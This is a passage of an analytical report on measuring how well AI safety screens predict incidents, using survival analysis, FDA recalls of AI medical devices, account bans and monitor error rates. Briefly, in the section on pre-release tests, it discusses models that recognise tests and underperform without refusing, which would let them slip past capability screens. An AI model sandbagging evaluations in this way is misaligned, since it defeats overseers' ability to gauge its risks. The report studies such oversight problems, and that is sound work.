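The 8% is roughly the share of users' queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges isn't the rate at which AI agents misbehave. If misbehaviour is rarer than malicious queries, Gemma's precision would be even lower than 35%.

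Kim and colleagues also found that error rates can change even when the base rate doesn't. Rewording the instructions moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking hardly changed. In a repeat test in September, four months after the first, Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate had risen from 7% to 15%. They attribute this to drift in the service they used to access the model. A provider that uses someone else's model for its screen could therefore see its false alarms double without changing anything.

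Some models also wrongly flagged a larger share of newer papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the real references in the main test and 76% of those in a set from 2024 and 2025. Many models tend to flag papers that appeared after their training data ends, because real but unfamiliar papers are harmless look-alikes of invented ones. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had about the same false-positive rate on both sets, so the problem isn't inevitable, though they may have seen those papers in training.

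### Tests before a model's release

A capability screen has to predict real use from tests run before deployment. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

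If models do worse on dangerous tasks when they recognise a test, the screen may pass some that it should have flagged, and its sensitivity in real use will be lower than measured. OpenAI tests model versions that almost never refuse, which addresses refusals but not necessarily a model that underperforms without refusing. Developers can also underestimate a model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

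This gap would be hard to measure because there are so few frontier models. Suppose a developer eventually learned that ten of its models had been dangerous, and that its screen had flagged all ten. The 95% confidence interval for the screen's sensitivity would still go down to 69%.

### Survival curves from a test bench

A developer could avoid waiting for real incidents by provoking failures in a laboratory and plotting how long each model lasts. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) did this in *Time-to-Inconsistency* with nine language models and 700 questions. They kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct, then challenged that answer up to eight times, for example by appealing to experts or claiming that most people disagree. They counted the first wrong answer as the event and measured time in rounds.

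The curves separated clearly. The median high-risk conversation failed after about four rounds, while the median low-risk one lasted roughly all eight. The hazard ratio ranged from 1.87 to 2.67 depending on the statistical model, and every log-rank p-value was below 0.001.

Li and colleagues don't make it entirely clear what defines the high-risk group. They describe it as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift (the total change in meaning from each prompt to the next), but they also find that cumulative drift lowers the risk of failure. Cumulative drift also grows with the length of a conversation. If any of their models used totals for whole conversations, long conversations would seem protected partly because they were long.

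They also built a monitor that raises an alert when failure seems likely within two rounds. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed, or 63%. The monitor gave an alert before the failure in 76% of those, and it also gave one in 19% of the conversations that never failed. If those two rates carried over to real conversations, and if conversations with and without an alert formed the two groups, the curves would end at these levels:

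| Conversations that fail | With an alert | Without an alert | Gap in points | Implied hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (test bench) | 13% | 67% | 54 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 69% | 97% | 28 | 11 |
| 1% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 3.6 | 13 |

(Alerts come partway through a conversation, so a real study couldn't assign the groups at the start as this table does.)

The 63% failure rate depends largely on the test's design, including the questions, the style of the challenges and the limit of eight rounds. If the risk were the same in every round, stopping after four would have produced a failure rate of about 39%. The screen's error rates may not carry over to real use either, because ordinary users probably don't challenge a correct answer eight times in a row, and their conversations could trigger fewer false alerts or different ones.

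The time axis counts rounds of user challenges, not weeks or months of use. A median of four rounds could take four minutes with a stubborn user, or years with users who rarely argue. To turn the curve into a forecast for a product, a provider would need to know how often and how persistently its users challenge correct answers.

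## A test on real AI products: recalls of medical devices

Public records make it possible to study what happens to medical devices that contain AI once they are in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, with the date of each decision, and keeps a separate database of recalls, so researchers can follow products from authorisation to any recorded recall. FDA had authorised about 1,450 of these devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

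In this test, each deployment is a product and each incident is a recall. FDA explains in *What is a Medical Device Recall?* that a recall can be a correction or a removal, and that companies nearly always start one voluntarily. Some recalls only change a label or a setting, so recalls are an imperfect record of harm.

The flag is the absence of a reported clinical study. It reflects how much evidence a manufacturer has made public, not what the device can do or who is using it, so it is neither a capability screen nor a misuse screen. We can't use it to judge whether the screens that AI developers use would work. But the statistical problems are the same, and here we can examine them with real counts.

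### Two studies of one register

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had at least one recall. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share still free of recalls was 96.6% at one year, 93.5% at three years and 91.8% at five. The last estimate implies that 8.2% of devices have a recall within five years. This is higher than 6.3% because many of the devices had been on the market for much less than five years.

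The curve also flattens, with the implied rate of first recalls falling from about 3.5% in the first year to 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Perhaps the worst devices were recalled early and left the comparison, or perhaps manufacturers fixed early faults. The later part of the curve is also based on older devices, which may differ from recent ones.

Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 events for the 60 recalled devices. These devices averaged 3.0 events each with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a few must have had many. Treating the 182 events as independent would produce confidence intervals roughly a third as wide as they should be. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their main comparison by asking only whether a device had any recall. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*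 (2026) handles repeats similarly, by timing the first recall and counting several on the same date as one.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for clearance year, medical specialty and type of manufacturer. The odds ratio for devices made by publicly traded companies was larger, at 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6). Both figures come from logistic regression, which doesn't account for when a recall happened, and the published survival curve pools all the devices. Lee and colleagues therefore show that a lack of reported validation is associated with recalls, but they don't show separated time-to-recall curves.

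*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did model the time to recall. It covered the 903 devices on FDA's list at the end of August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. These must be largely the same devices that Lee and colleagues studied, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices, a large difference for three extra months, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

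Ren and colleagues used a Weibull model, in which the hazard can rise or fall steadily over time and each characteristic multiplies it by a constant. They had more than 30 candidate characteristics and only 43 recalls, so they fitted the model with a Bayesian prior that pulls weak effects towards zero. Among the characteristics were two sources of safety reports. MAUDE is FDA's database of adverse event reports, and CORE-DB collects manufacturers' safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Some of the results were:

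| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physical device as well as software | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Named in CORE-DB only | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Named in both databases | 2.77 | 0.87 to 14.28 |
| No information about a clinical study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The paper's headline finding is in the last row, although its interval includes 1. Ren and colleagues counted a characteristic as associated with recalls if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it raised the hazard, or at least 80% that it lowered it. This threshold is low, because in an analysis without the prior, a characteristic with no effect would meet it about 40% of the time. The prior probably makes this rarer. Only two of the eleven associations they list have 95% intervals that exclude 1.

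### Missing evidence as a flag

The 903 devices and their characteristics come from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. A clinical performance study was on record for 505 devices. For 218, the public documents stated that there had been none, and for the other 180 they didn't specify. Recalls affected 13 of the 505, 17 of the 218 and 13 of the 180. If both of the last two groups count as flagged, the two-by-two table is:

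| | Recall | No recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (no study, or no information) | 30 | 368 | 398 |
| Unflagged (study reported) | 13 | 492 | 505 |
| Total | 43 | 860 | 903 |

The PPV is 7.5%, the NPV 97.4%, the sensitivity 70% and the specificity 57%. The risk ratio is 2.9, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 5.5. Ren and colleagues don't report these measures. They were calculated for this report from the crude counts, and they don't account for how long each device had been on the market.

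A ratio near 3 gives weak classification, as the earlier examples showed. The sensitivity of 70% also looks better than it is, because the flag covers 44% of all devices. The flag caught 30 of the 43 recalled devices, while a random flag of the same size would be expected to catch 19.

The crude counts imply a hazard ratio of about 3, well above the model's 1.39. The main reason is probably that the crude ratio compares devices using the flag alone, while the model estimates how much the flag adds to everything else known about the device, including whether safety reports have named it. If poor testing leads to faults, faults to reports, and reports to a recall, the model will attribute much of the effect to the reports. The prior also pulls the model's estimate towards 1. A hospital that knew only whether a study existed would want the crude ratio, and one with the full records would want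 the adjusted ratio.

Flagging every product that includes hardware is much simpler than flagging missing evidence, and it does better on the same data. Of the 239 products that combine software with a physical device, 29 had a recall, compared with 14 of the 664 that are software alone. The hardware flag would have a sensitivity of 67%, a specificity of 76%, a PPV of 12.1% and a risk ratio of 5.8. It would catch one fewer recalled device than the missing-evidence flag but raise 160 fewer false alarms. A new screen should probably have to outperform an obvious alternative like this one.

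Hardware matters partly because recalls have many causes. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that software design accounted for 42% of 162 AI device recalls. About a fifth came from the design of the device or its manufacturing process, or from lapses in controlling that process. A clinical study might well miss a later lapse in a factory. Such recalls are background incidents for this flag and pull its hazard ratio towards 1, as incidents at ordinary deployments did in the mixture model.

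#### Unequal follow-up

The list runs from 1995 to August 2024, so a device cleared in the last week counts as recall-free if it went only a few days without a recall. The 4.8% of devices with a recall is therefore not a base rate for any fixed period after clearance.

This could distort the comparison if flagged devices tend to be older or newer than the rest. In an extreme case, every flagged device might have been on the market for five years and every unflagged one for one year. Even if the flag had no predictive value, the overall curve from Lee and colleagues would then give recall risks of 8.2% and 3.4%, a ratio of 2.4. The real imbalance is surely smaller. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether FDA had cleared a device before 2020 and still found an odds ratio of 2.8, though adjusting for two broad periods can't remove all of the difference in age. Separate Kaplan-Meier curves for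 the 398 and the 505 devices would largely resolve this.

#### Other base rates

If the flag's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, Bayes' rule would give these results where recalls are rarer or more common:

| Share with a recall | PPV | NPV | Gap in points | Implied hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 99.5% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 4.8% (observed) | 7.5% | 97.4% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 29.0% | 88.3% | 17.3 | 2.8 |

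As with the earlier screens, the PPV changes far more than the hazard ratio. A regulator might consider pausing sales of flagged devices at a PPV of 29%, but probably not at 1.6%.

#### Other definitions of the flag

A device marked "no study reported" may still have been studied. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the public summaries leave out most of the information that a manufacturer may submit. The flag therefore partly measures how much a company discloses.

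A stricter standard of evidence doesn't necessarily make a better flag. Among the 505 devices with a reported study, Windecker and colleagues found 41 with a prospective non-randomised study and 12 with a randomised one. Four of these 53 devices (7.5%) had a recall. If we flagged every device without a known prospective or randomised study, 39 of the 850 flagged devices (4.6%) would have a recall, a lower rate than among the unflagged devices. With only four recalls in the unflagged group, this difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for 4 in 53 runs from about 3% to 18%. Manufacturers may also run stronger studies for riskier devices.

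An even stricter screen would flag every device without a registered trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that such trials exist for 0.3% of cleared radiology tools. The screen would therefore flag nearly every radiology device, so its PPV would be almost exactly the base rate.

### A flag that arrives during follow-up

The safety databases seem to offer a much better flag. MAUDE or CORE-DB named 77 of the 903 devices, and 21 of those had a recall, compared with 22 of the other 826. Side by side, the three flags give:

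| Flag | Devices flagged | PPV | NPV | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported | 398 | 7.5% | 97.4% | 70% | 57% | 2.9 |
| Physical device as well as software | 239 | 12.1% | 97.9% | 67% | 76% | 5.8 |
| Named in a safety database | 77 | 27.3% | 97.3% | 49% | 93% | 10.2 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others. Whether a device has hardware or a published study is known on the day FDA clears it, whereas safety reports accumulate afterwards. Ren and colleagues coded each device by whether it had been named in a safety report by the end of August 2024, and their model treats that as a fixed characteristic. A device cleared in 2018 and first named in 2023 therefore counts as flagged from 2018.

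For a typical radiology device with a usage problem reported in CORE-DB and no clinical study, the model estimates a 5.3% chance of a recall within 30 days of clearance and a 48.8% chance within a year (interval 9.8% to 98.3%). Nobody could make that forecast at clearance, because the CORE-DB report might not appear for years.

#### Immortal time

Counting a device as flagged before its first report repeats the mistake of counting an account flagged in June as flagged from January. Epidemiologists call the wrongly credited period "immortal time" because, by design, no member of the flagged group can have had the event during that period. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, give the example of the Nobel Prize. Winners have to live long enough to receive it, so counting them as winners from the date of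 their discovery makes the prize appear to prolong life.

The same thing can happen with a meaningless flag. Suppose FDA clears 1,000 devices on one day, and each year 10% of the devices not yet recalled are recalled. On the first anniversary, half of the remaining 900 devices, chosen at random, receive a safety report. In the second year, 45 of the 450 devices with a report are recalled, and so are 45 of the 450 without one.

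Someone who looks back after two years will find 45 recalls among 450 named devices and 145 among 550 unnamed ones. All 100 first-year recalls fall in the unnamed group, because those devices left before any reports arrived. If recalls happen halfway through the year on average, the yearly rates are:

| How the analyst counts time | Named | Unnamed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from clearance, in their final group | 5.1% | 15.6% | 0.33 |
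| Named devices from the report, others from clearance | 10.5% | 15.6% | 0.67 |
| Everyone from the first anniversary | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.00 |
| Each device as unnamed until its report, then as named | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.00 |

In the first row, a random report looks strongly protective. Moving the clock for the named devices alone, as in the second row, removes only part of the error, because the early events still all belong to the comparison group. Yang and colleagues make the same point about exposed patients.

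This bias can even make a risk factor look protective. *Infectious Burden and Immortal-Time Bias During AML Induction* describes leukaemia patients for whom infection during treatment seemed to cut the hazard of death by more than half (hazard ratio 0.45). Five of the six patients who died early had no recorded infection because they hadn't lived long enough to develop one. Analyses that excluded the early deaths gave a ratio of about 0.59, with intervals that included 1.

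The error is also common. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned starting point. In one chemotherapy example, the hazard ratio was 0.56 with immortal time and 1.12 without it.

#### Overlap between the flag and the recall

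For the devices, immortal time would make the association between reports and recalls look weaker than it is, yet devices named in reports had ten times the recall risk. Either the true association is even stronger, or something else inflates the estimate.

One possible explanation is that the flag and the outcome sometimes record the same event. A European safety notice is a manufacturer's message about a corrective action, and a correction can count as a recall in the United States, so a company that fixes one fault worldwide could produce both a notice and a recall. The counts fit this explanation. Of the 41 devices named in CORE-DB, with or without a MAUDE report, 15 had a recall (37%), compared with 6 of the 36 named only in MAUDE (17%). Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to reporting mechanisms, since manufacturers issue the notices while many kinds of users report to MAUDE.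 Both explanations may be partly right.

A recall might also prompt reports, for instance by making doctors look for a fault they had ignored. The coding counts reports through the end of the study, so a report that arrives after a recall still puts the device in the flagged group.

A little overlap would weaken the association, but removing it would take a lot. Suppose 10 of the 21 recalled devices were named only because of their recall. Moving them to the unflagged group leaves 11 recalls among 67 flagged devices and 32 among 836 others. The risk ratio falls from 10.2 to 4.3, and the sensitivity from 49% to 26%. If 18 of the 21 were moved, the association would almost disappear.

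Ren and colleagues discuss three limitations: they used only the US list, had too little data to study interactions between characteristics, and grouped together very different kinds of devices. They don't discuss the timing of the reports.

### Starting the clock at the flag

The usual remedy is to group devices by the flags they have on one date and count time from that date. Statisticians call this landmark analysis. Anderson, Cain and Gelber introduced it in 1983 to compare cancer patients who had responded to chemotherapy with those who hadn't. The analysis excludes everyone who had the event or left the study before the chosen date. The third row of the invented example uses this method.

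Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, value landmarking for its transparency, since it gives ordinary Kaplan-Meier curves for two groups that really existed at the landmark time. But the choice of that time is partly arbitrary, and the analysis discards every earlier event. That loss would be severe for the AI devices. A quarter of the 43 recalls came within about nine months of clearance and half within fifteen, so a landmark at fifteen months would leave only about 21.

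The groups also become more alike after the landmark, because some unflagged devices acquire flags. If flags are permanent and a flag multiplies the hazard by H from the day it arrives, Putter and van Houwelingen show that the hazard ratio at a later time is

landmark hazard ratio = H / [1 + (H − 1)u]

where u is the share of the originally unflagged devices, among those still free of events, that have since been flagged. With H = 10 and u = 5%, the ratio is 10/1.45, or 6.9. A small number of late flags can thus hide a good part of a strong association, because those few devices contribute so much of the unflagged group's risk.

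The alternative is a Cox regression in which each device counts as unflagged until its first report and as flagged from then on. It keeps all the events and doesn't dilute H, but it doesn't produce a pair of curves as naturally. Putter and van Houwelingen compared the two methods on 103 patients waiting for heart transplants, 75 of whom died. For transplants with a poor tissue match, the time-dependent regression gave a hazard ratio of 1.83. Landmarks at 1, 1.5 and 2 months gave 1.75, 1.29 and 1.54, with only 48, 40 and 32 deaths left to analyse. All the confidence intervals were wide. Weymann, Krebs and Regier (2024), in *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine*, likewise warn that results can be highly sensitive to the choice of landmark and note that few researchers try more than one.

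A third option keeps the curves but drops the single fixed landmark. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes matching each treated patient with one still untreated at the same moment and giving both the same starting date. Here, each device would enter on the day of its first report, paired with a device of the same age that had no report or recall by then. The curves would then show how much more likely a device with a new report is to be recalled in the next year than a similar device without one, which is what a hospital wants to know when it reads the report.

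Yang and colleagues caution that such methods don't make the groups comparable in every other respect, which matters when testing whether a treatment works. But a screen only has to predict, so it doesn't matter why named devices are riskier, as long as the report came before the recall.

All these methods need the date of the flag, so *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* advises researchers to record when they learned of any characteristic that appears after the start. The recall date also needs care. According to FDA's *Medical Device Recalls*, the posting date in the database is the day FDA classified the recall, which may be after the company contacted its customers. A report prompted by the company's letter could then seem to predict the recall.

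The necessary dates seem to exist for the AI devices. Windecker and colleagues collected the recall date and the posting date, and Ren and colleagues used publication dates to exclude reports after August 2024. A reanalysis could move each device into the flagged group on the day of its first report and leave out any notice about the same corrective action as the recall. The hazard ratio would still be imprecise, because there are at most 21 recalls among named devices.

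## How acting on a flag changes the curves

AI medical devices without a published clinical study stayed on the market like the rest, so their recalls show roughly what happens when nobody acts on a flag. Medical researchers can create the same conditions for a new test by withholding its results from doctors while following the patients. AI providers, however, usually act on a flag at once. They may also watch flagged accounts more closely, and they withdraw models for reasons unrelated to flags. Acting on flags tends to hide a real difference in risk, closer monitoring can create an apparent difference where none exists, and withdrawing models can make incidents look more likely than they are.

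### Bans that prevent incidents

The provider with 10,000 customers flagged 500 of them and took no action, and 40 of the 500 had an incident within a year. Suppose it had instead cut off all 500 after seven days, the period OpenAI usually allows after a warning. If incidents come at a steady pace, fewer than one of the 40 would have happened in that week. If the banned customers were counted as free of incidents for the rest of the year, the flagged curve would end at about 99.85%, above the unflagged curve at 99.4%, and the same screen would seem to pick out the safer customers. If less thorough enforcement prevented 37 of the 40 incidents, about 0.6% of each group would have an incident, and the curves could coincide.

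The bias can also get into the next version of the screen. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how this can happen with models that predict hospital readmissions. If staff successfully help the patients a model flags, and developers retrain the model on the good results, it can underestimate the risk for later patients who get no help.

An intervention milder than a ban also lowers a model's measured performance. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (2017), Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues simulated patients and a model that predicted each patient's risk if untreated. When nobody received treatment, the model's c-index (or AUROC) was 0.67. They then gave half the patients a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome. The c-index was 0.66 when they chose those patients at random, 0.63 when riskier patients were more likely to get the treatment,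 and 0.59 when nearly everyone above a risk of 18% got it. That strict threshold, which works much like an automatic ban, removed almost half of the c-index's margin over 0.5, the value expected by chance.

### Why overturned bans don't measure precision

Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million in its January 2026 update. The older rows below come from Anthropic's February and August 2025 updates.

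| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

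Anthropic overturned 42,000 of its latest 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%, but more may have been mistaken because only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal. The users who appealed are also unlikely to be typical. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and so do people who can simply open another account. If all the banned users had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, Anthropic would have overturned 1.2 million bans. The true number of mistakes could be anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or outside that range if reviewers often get appeals wrong.

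The number of overturned bans also depends on the appeals process. OpenAI tells developers that it currently can't unblock an individual safety identifier, so the number of these blocks reversed would be zero no matter how many were mistakes.

Even a perfect review of every ban would show only whether each account broke a rule. The PPV depends on how many of the banned accounts would have had an incident if they had stayed open, and the bans prevent anybody from observing that. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, as well as for misuse. A reviewer can confirm that somebody used Claude from an unsupported country, but that doesn't make an incident likely.

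### Bans as censoring

An analyst might instead treat each ban as ordinary censoring. If the provider bans all 500 flagged customers on day seven, their curve stops there. If it bans only some of them, the curve continues, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the banned customers would have had incidents at the same rate as those that remain.

Suppose reviewers check the 500 flagged customers on the first day and ban the 200 worst, who would have had 36 of the 40 incidents. The other 300 have 4 incidents, so the estimated risk for flagged customers is 1.3% and the hazard ratio is about 2. Without the bans, the risk would have been 8% and the ratio 13.

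Inverse-probability weighting tries to correct this by letting accounts that escaped a ban stand in for similar accounts that didn't. The analyst estimates each account's probability of a ban from its recorded features, drops the banned accounts, and gives each remaining one a weight of

1 / (1 − probability of a ban)

Suppose the reviewers had time to ban only 150 of the 200 worst customers, and chance decided which 50 they missed. Each of the 200 had a 25% chance of being missed, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 4. If the 50 are as risky as the other 150, they have 9 incidents, which count as 36. The remaining 300 customers had no chance of a ban, so their 4 incidents count once each. The weighted total is 40 incidents among 500 customers, or 8%, which is the correct rate without bans. Without weights, it would be 13 among 350, or 3.7%.

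The weighting works only if the study recorded everything the reviewers based their decisions on. If they had read the customers' messages and spared the 50 mildest cases, those 50 might have had only 3 incidents. The weighted estimate would then be 16 in 500, or 3.2%, and analysts could not detect the error from the data.

Weighting also needs some accounts of every kind to escape, a condition statisticians call positivity. If only two of the 200 worst customers escaped, each would represent 100 customers, and a single incident would move the estimate for the whole flagged group by 20 percentage points. If none escaped, there would be no accounts to represent them. When a provider bans every flagged account, its data contain no information about what flagged accounts do if left alone, and weighting cannot supply it.

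In their strict-threshold simulation, Pajouheshnia and colleagues found that weighting gave an average c-index of 0.57, slightly worse than ignoring the treatment. The estimates also varied widely between simulated datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.02 for untreated patients. Real studies have the same difficulty. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) did not use this kind of evaluation because its data supported neither positivity nor the assumption that the records captured every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

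A ban also ends the follow-up of an account, but the person who used it can still cause an incident. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government that the company had banned a ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated system detected it (O'Leary, 2026). The user carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the user's name became public. A study that followed accounts would censor the flagged one in June 2025 with no incident. If it assigned the shooting to the second account, it would count the incident as one the screen missed, although the screen had flagged the person's other account eight months earlier.

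### Models that retire before anything happens

Anthropic retires older models to free capacity for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both retired in 2026, about 12 and 14 months after the dates in their names. Requests to a retired model fail, so it can no longer cause an incident there. (Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the platforms they run, so a model may stay in use elsewhere.)

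Retirement is a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event of interest from happening. The Kaplan-Meier method treats a retired deployment as if it could still have an unobserved incident, so it overestimates how many deployments will actually have one. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) notes that the bias is upward whether or not the competing events are independent.

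The Aalen-Johansen estimator avoids this by adding up incidents instead of multiplying survival. At each incident, it takes the share of deployments still free of both incidents and retirement, and multiplies it by the fraction of those under follow-up that have the incident:

cumulative incidence(t) = Σ S(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ

Here S counts both kinds of event, while dᵢ counts only incidents. Among the ten invented deployments, C was a flagged one that left at month 7. If the provider had retired it, the calculation for the flagged group would be:

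| Month | Event | Free of both events just before | Fraction with an incident | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A has an incident | 1.00 | 1/5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | B has an incident | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 7 | C retires | 0.60 | 0/3 | 0 |
| 9 | D has an incident | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.20 |

The total is 60%, matching the three incidents among five deployments. One minus Kaplan-Meier gave 70% because it used D's outcome to estimate what would have happened to C. If G also retired, the unflagged group's figure would fall from 47% to 40%. With complete records like these, simple counting gives the same answers, but the estimator also works when other deployments leave for unknown reasons.

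The Kaplan-Meier error grows with the number of competing events. In *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) followed 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. Blood cancer developed in 120 of them, and 199 died without it. The estimated share with cancer by age 40 was 47.8% by Kaplan-Meier, but 31.8% when deaths without cancer were treated as competing events. In a second group, 25 of 305 breast cancer patients died of other causes, and the same two methods estimated the share who had died of breast cancer by 15 years at 18.6% and 17.6%.

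As a rule of thumb, *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends allowing for competing events if they are at least as common as the event of interest or affect more than 10% of subjects. A two-year study of frontier models will easily meet both conditions.

Cumulative incidence is the right measure for forecasting how many deployments will have an incident, but it can mislead about which ones are more dangerous while in use. Suppose flagged and unflagged deployments both have a 2% chance of an incident each month, but the flagged ones retire after six months and the others after twelve. About 11% of the flagged group and 22% of the unflagged group will have an incident. A Cox regression that censors deployments when they retire would give a hazard ratio of 1, because the monthly risk is the same. A study should therefore report both the cumulative incidence and the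 hazard ratio.

The same estimator can count bans as competing events. If the 200 worst customers were banned on the first day, it would put the flagged group's risk at 4 in 500, or 0.8%. That forecast is accurate as long as the provider keeps banning such customers, but it is a tenth of the group's risk without bans.

A temporary withdrawal interrupts follow-up without ending it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to its Fable 5 model two weeks after the US government imposed export controls on it. An analyst would leave those two weeks out of the affected customers' follow-up and resume it once they regained access, because incidents could then happen again.

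### More incidents where the provider looks harder

Suppose the screen is useless, so 2% of both flagged and unflagged customers have an incident within the year. Investigators read the flagged customers' logs and find 90% of their incidents, but find only 30% of the unflagged customers' incidents.

| | Customers | True incidents | Incidents found | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 10 | 9 | 1.8% |
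| Unflagged | 9,500 | 190 | 57 | 0.6% |

The flagged group seems to have three times the risk. When incidents are rare, the recorded ratio is roughly the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates, here 1 × 3. Delays have a similar effect. If the provider eventually found every incident but took three months longer for unflagged customers, at the end of the year it would know of only about nine months' worth of theirs, and the recorded ratio would be about 1.3.

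Criminologists have tested closer supervision in randomised trials. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates crime programmes, describes one in Philadelphia by Hyatt and Barnes (2017). A computer model had classified everyone in the trial as likely to commit a serious offence within two years. The trial randomly assigned 447 cases to intensive supervision, with weekly meetings and monthly drug tests, and 385 to ordinary probation. After a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in new criminal charges, but 29% of the intensively supervised group had a hearing for breaking the conditions of their probation, compared with 12.4% of the others.

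A study that counted those hearings as incidents would have found 2.3 times as much risk in one group as in the other, even though the two groups started out alike. Some of the extra violations were probably real, because people with more appointments have more chances to miss one. An AI provider that imposes extra rules on flagged customers would also give those customers more rules to break. RAND's *Intensive Probation and Parole* (1996) reported similar results from 14 jurisdictions, where closer supervision increased technical violations without reducing new arrests.

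New charges were a fairer outcome in Philadelphia because the police can discover a crime without the probation officer's help. For an AI provider, the closest equivalent is an incident reported by someone outside the company. Suppose outsiders report 20% of the incidents in each group, or 2 from flagged customers and 38 from the rest. Both rates are then 0.4%, which removes the false difference but leaves out most of the data. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both proactive detection and user reports, so a provider with both sources could analyse them separately. It could also investigate 500 randomly chosen unflagged customers as thoroughly as the flagged ones. In the example, it would expect to find 9 incidents in each group of 500.

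Enforcement lowers the hazard ratio by preventing incidents in the flagged group, while closer watching raises it by finding more of the incidents that occur. If warnings prevented two-thirds of the flagged group's incidents and closer watching tripled the share found, the ratio would happen to be about the same as if no one had acted on the flag.

### Measuring risk without enforcement

To learn how risky flagged accounts are when nobody intervenes, a provider has to leave some of them alone, or find some that it already leaves alone.

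The provider could run the screen silently for a while, hiding its flags from everyone who handles enforcement or investigates incidents. This removes the effects of both bans and closer watching. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, agree that pausing an established intervention allows an unbiased evaluation, but point out that the provider then has to furlough or reassign the team that runs it. A new screen is easier to test, because the provider can keep its existing safeguards in place and run the new screen silently beside them. The result then applies only to accounts that the old safeguards leave open. The provider could also apply the new screen to last year's logs, since nobody could have acted on its flags then.

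Running a screen silently, without acting on its flags, is defensible for spam but not for signs that somebody may be planning to kill. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account and was still sued over what else it should have done. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and that its global affairs team overruled them. In February, O'Leary had written that OpenAI saw no credible and imminent planning at the time, but that under its new rules it would refer such an account to the police. A provider that stored a flag like that unread would have a much weaker defence. Providers would therefore have to exempt the most severe categories from the silent period, act on those flags immediately, and accept that the study can't estimate the untreated risk in those categories.

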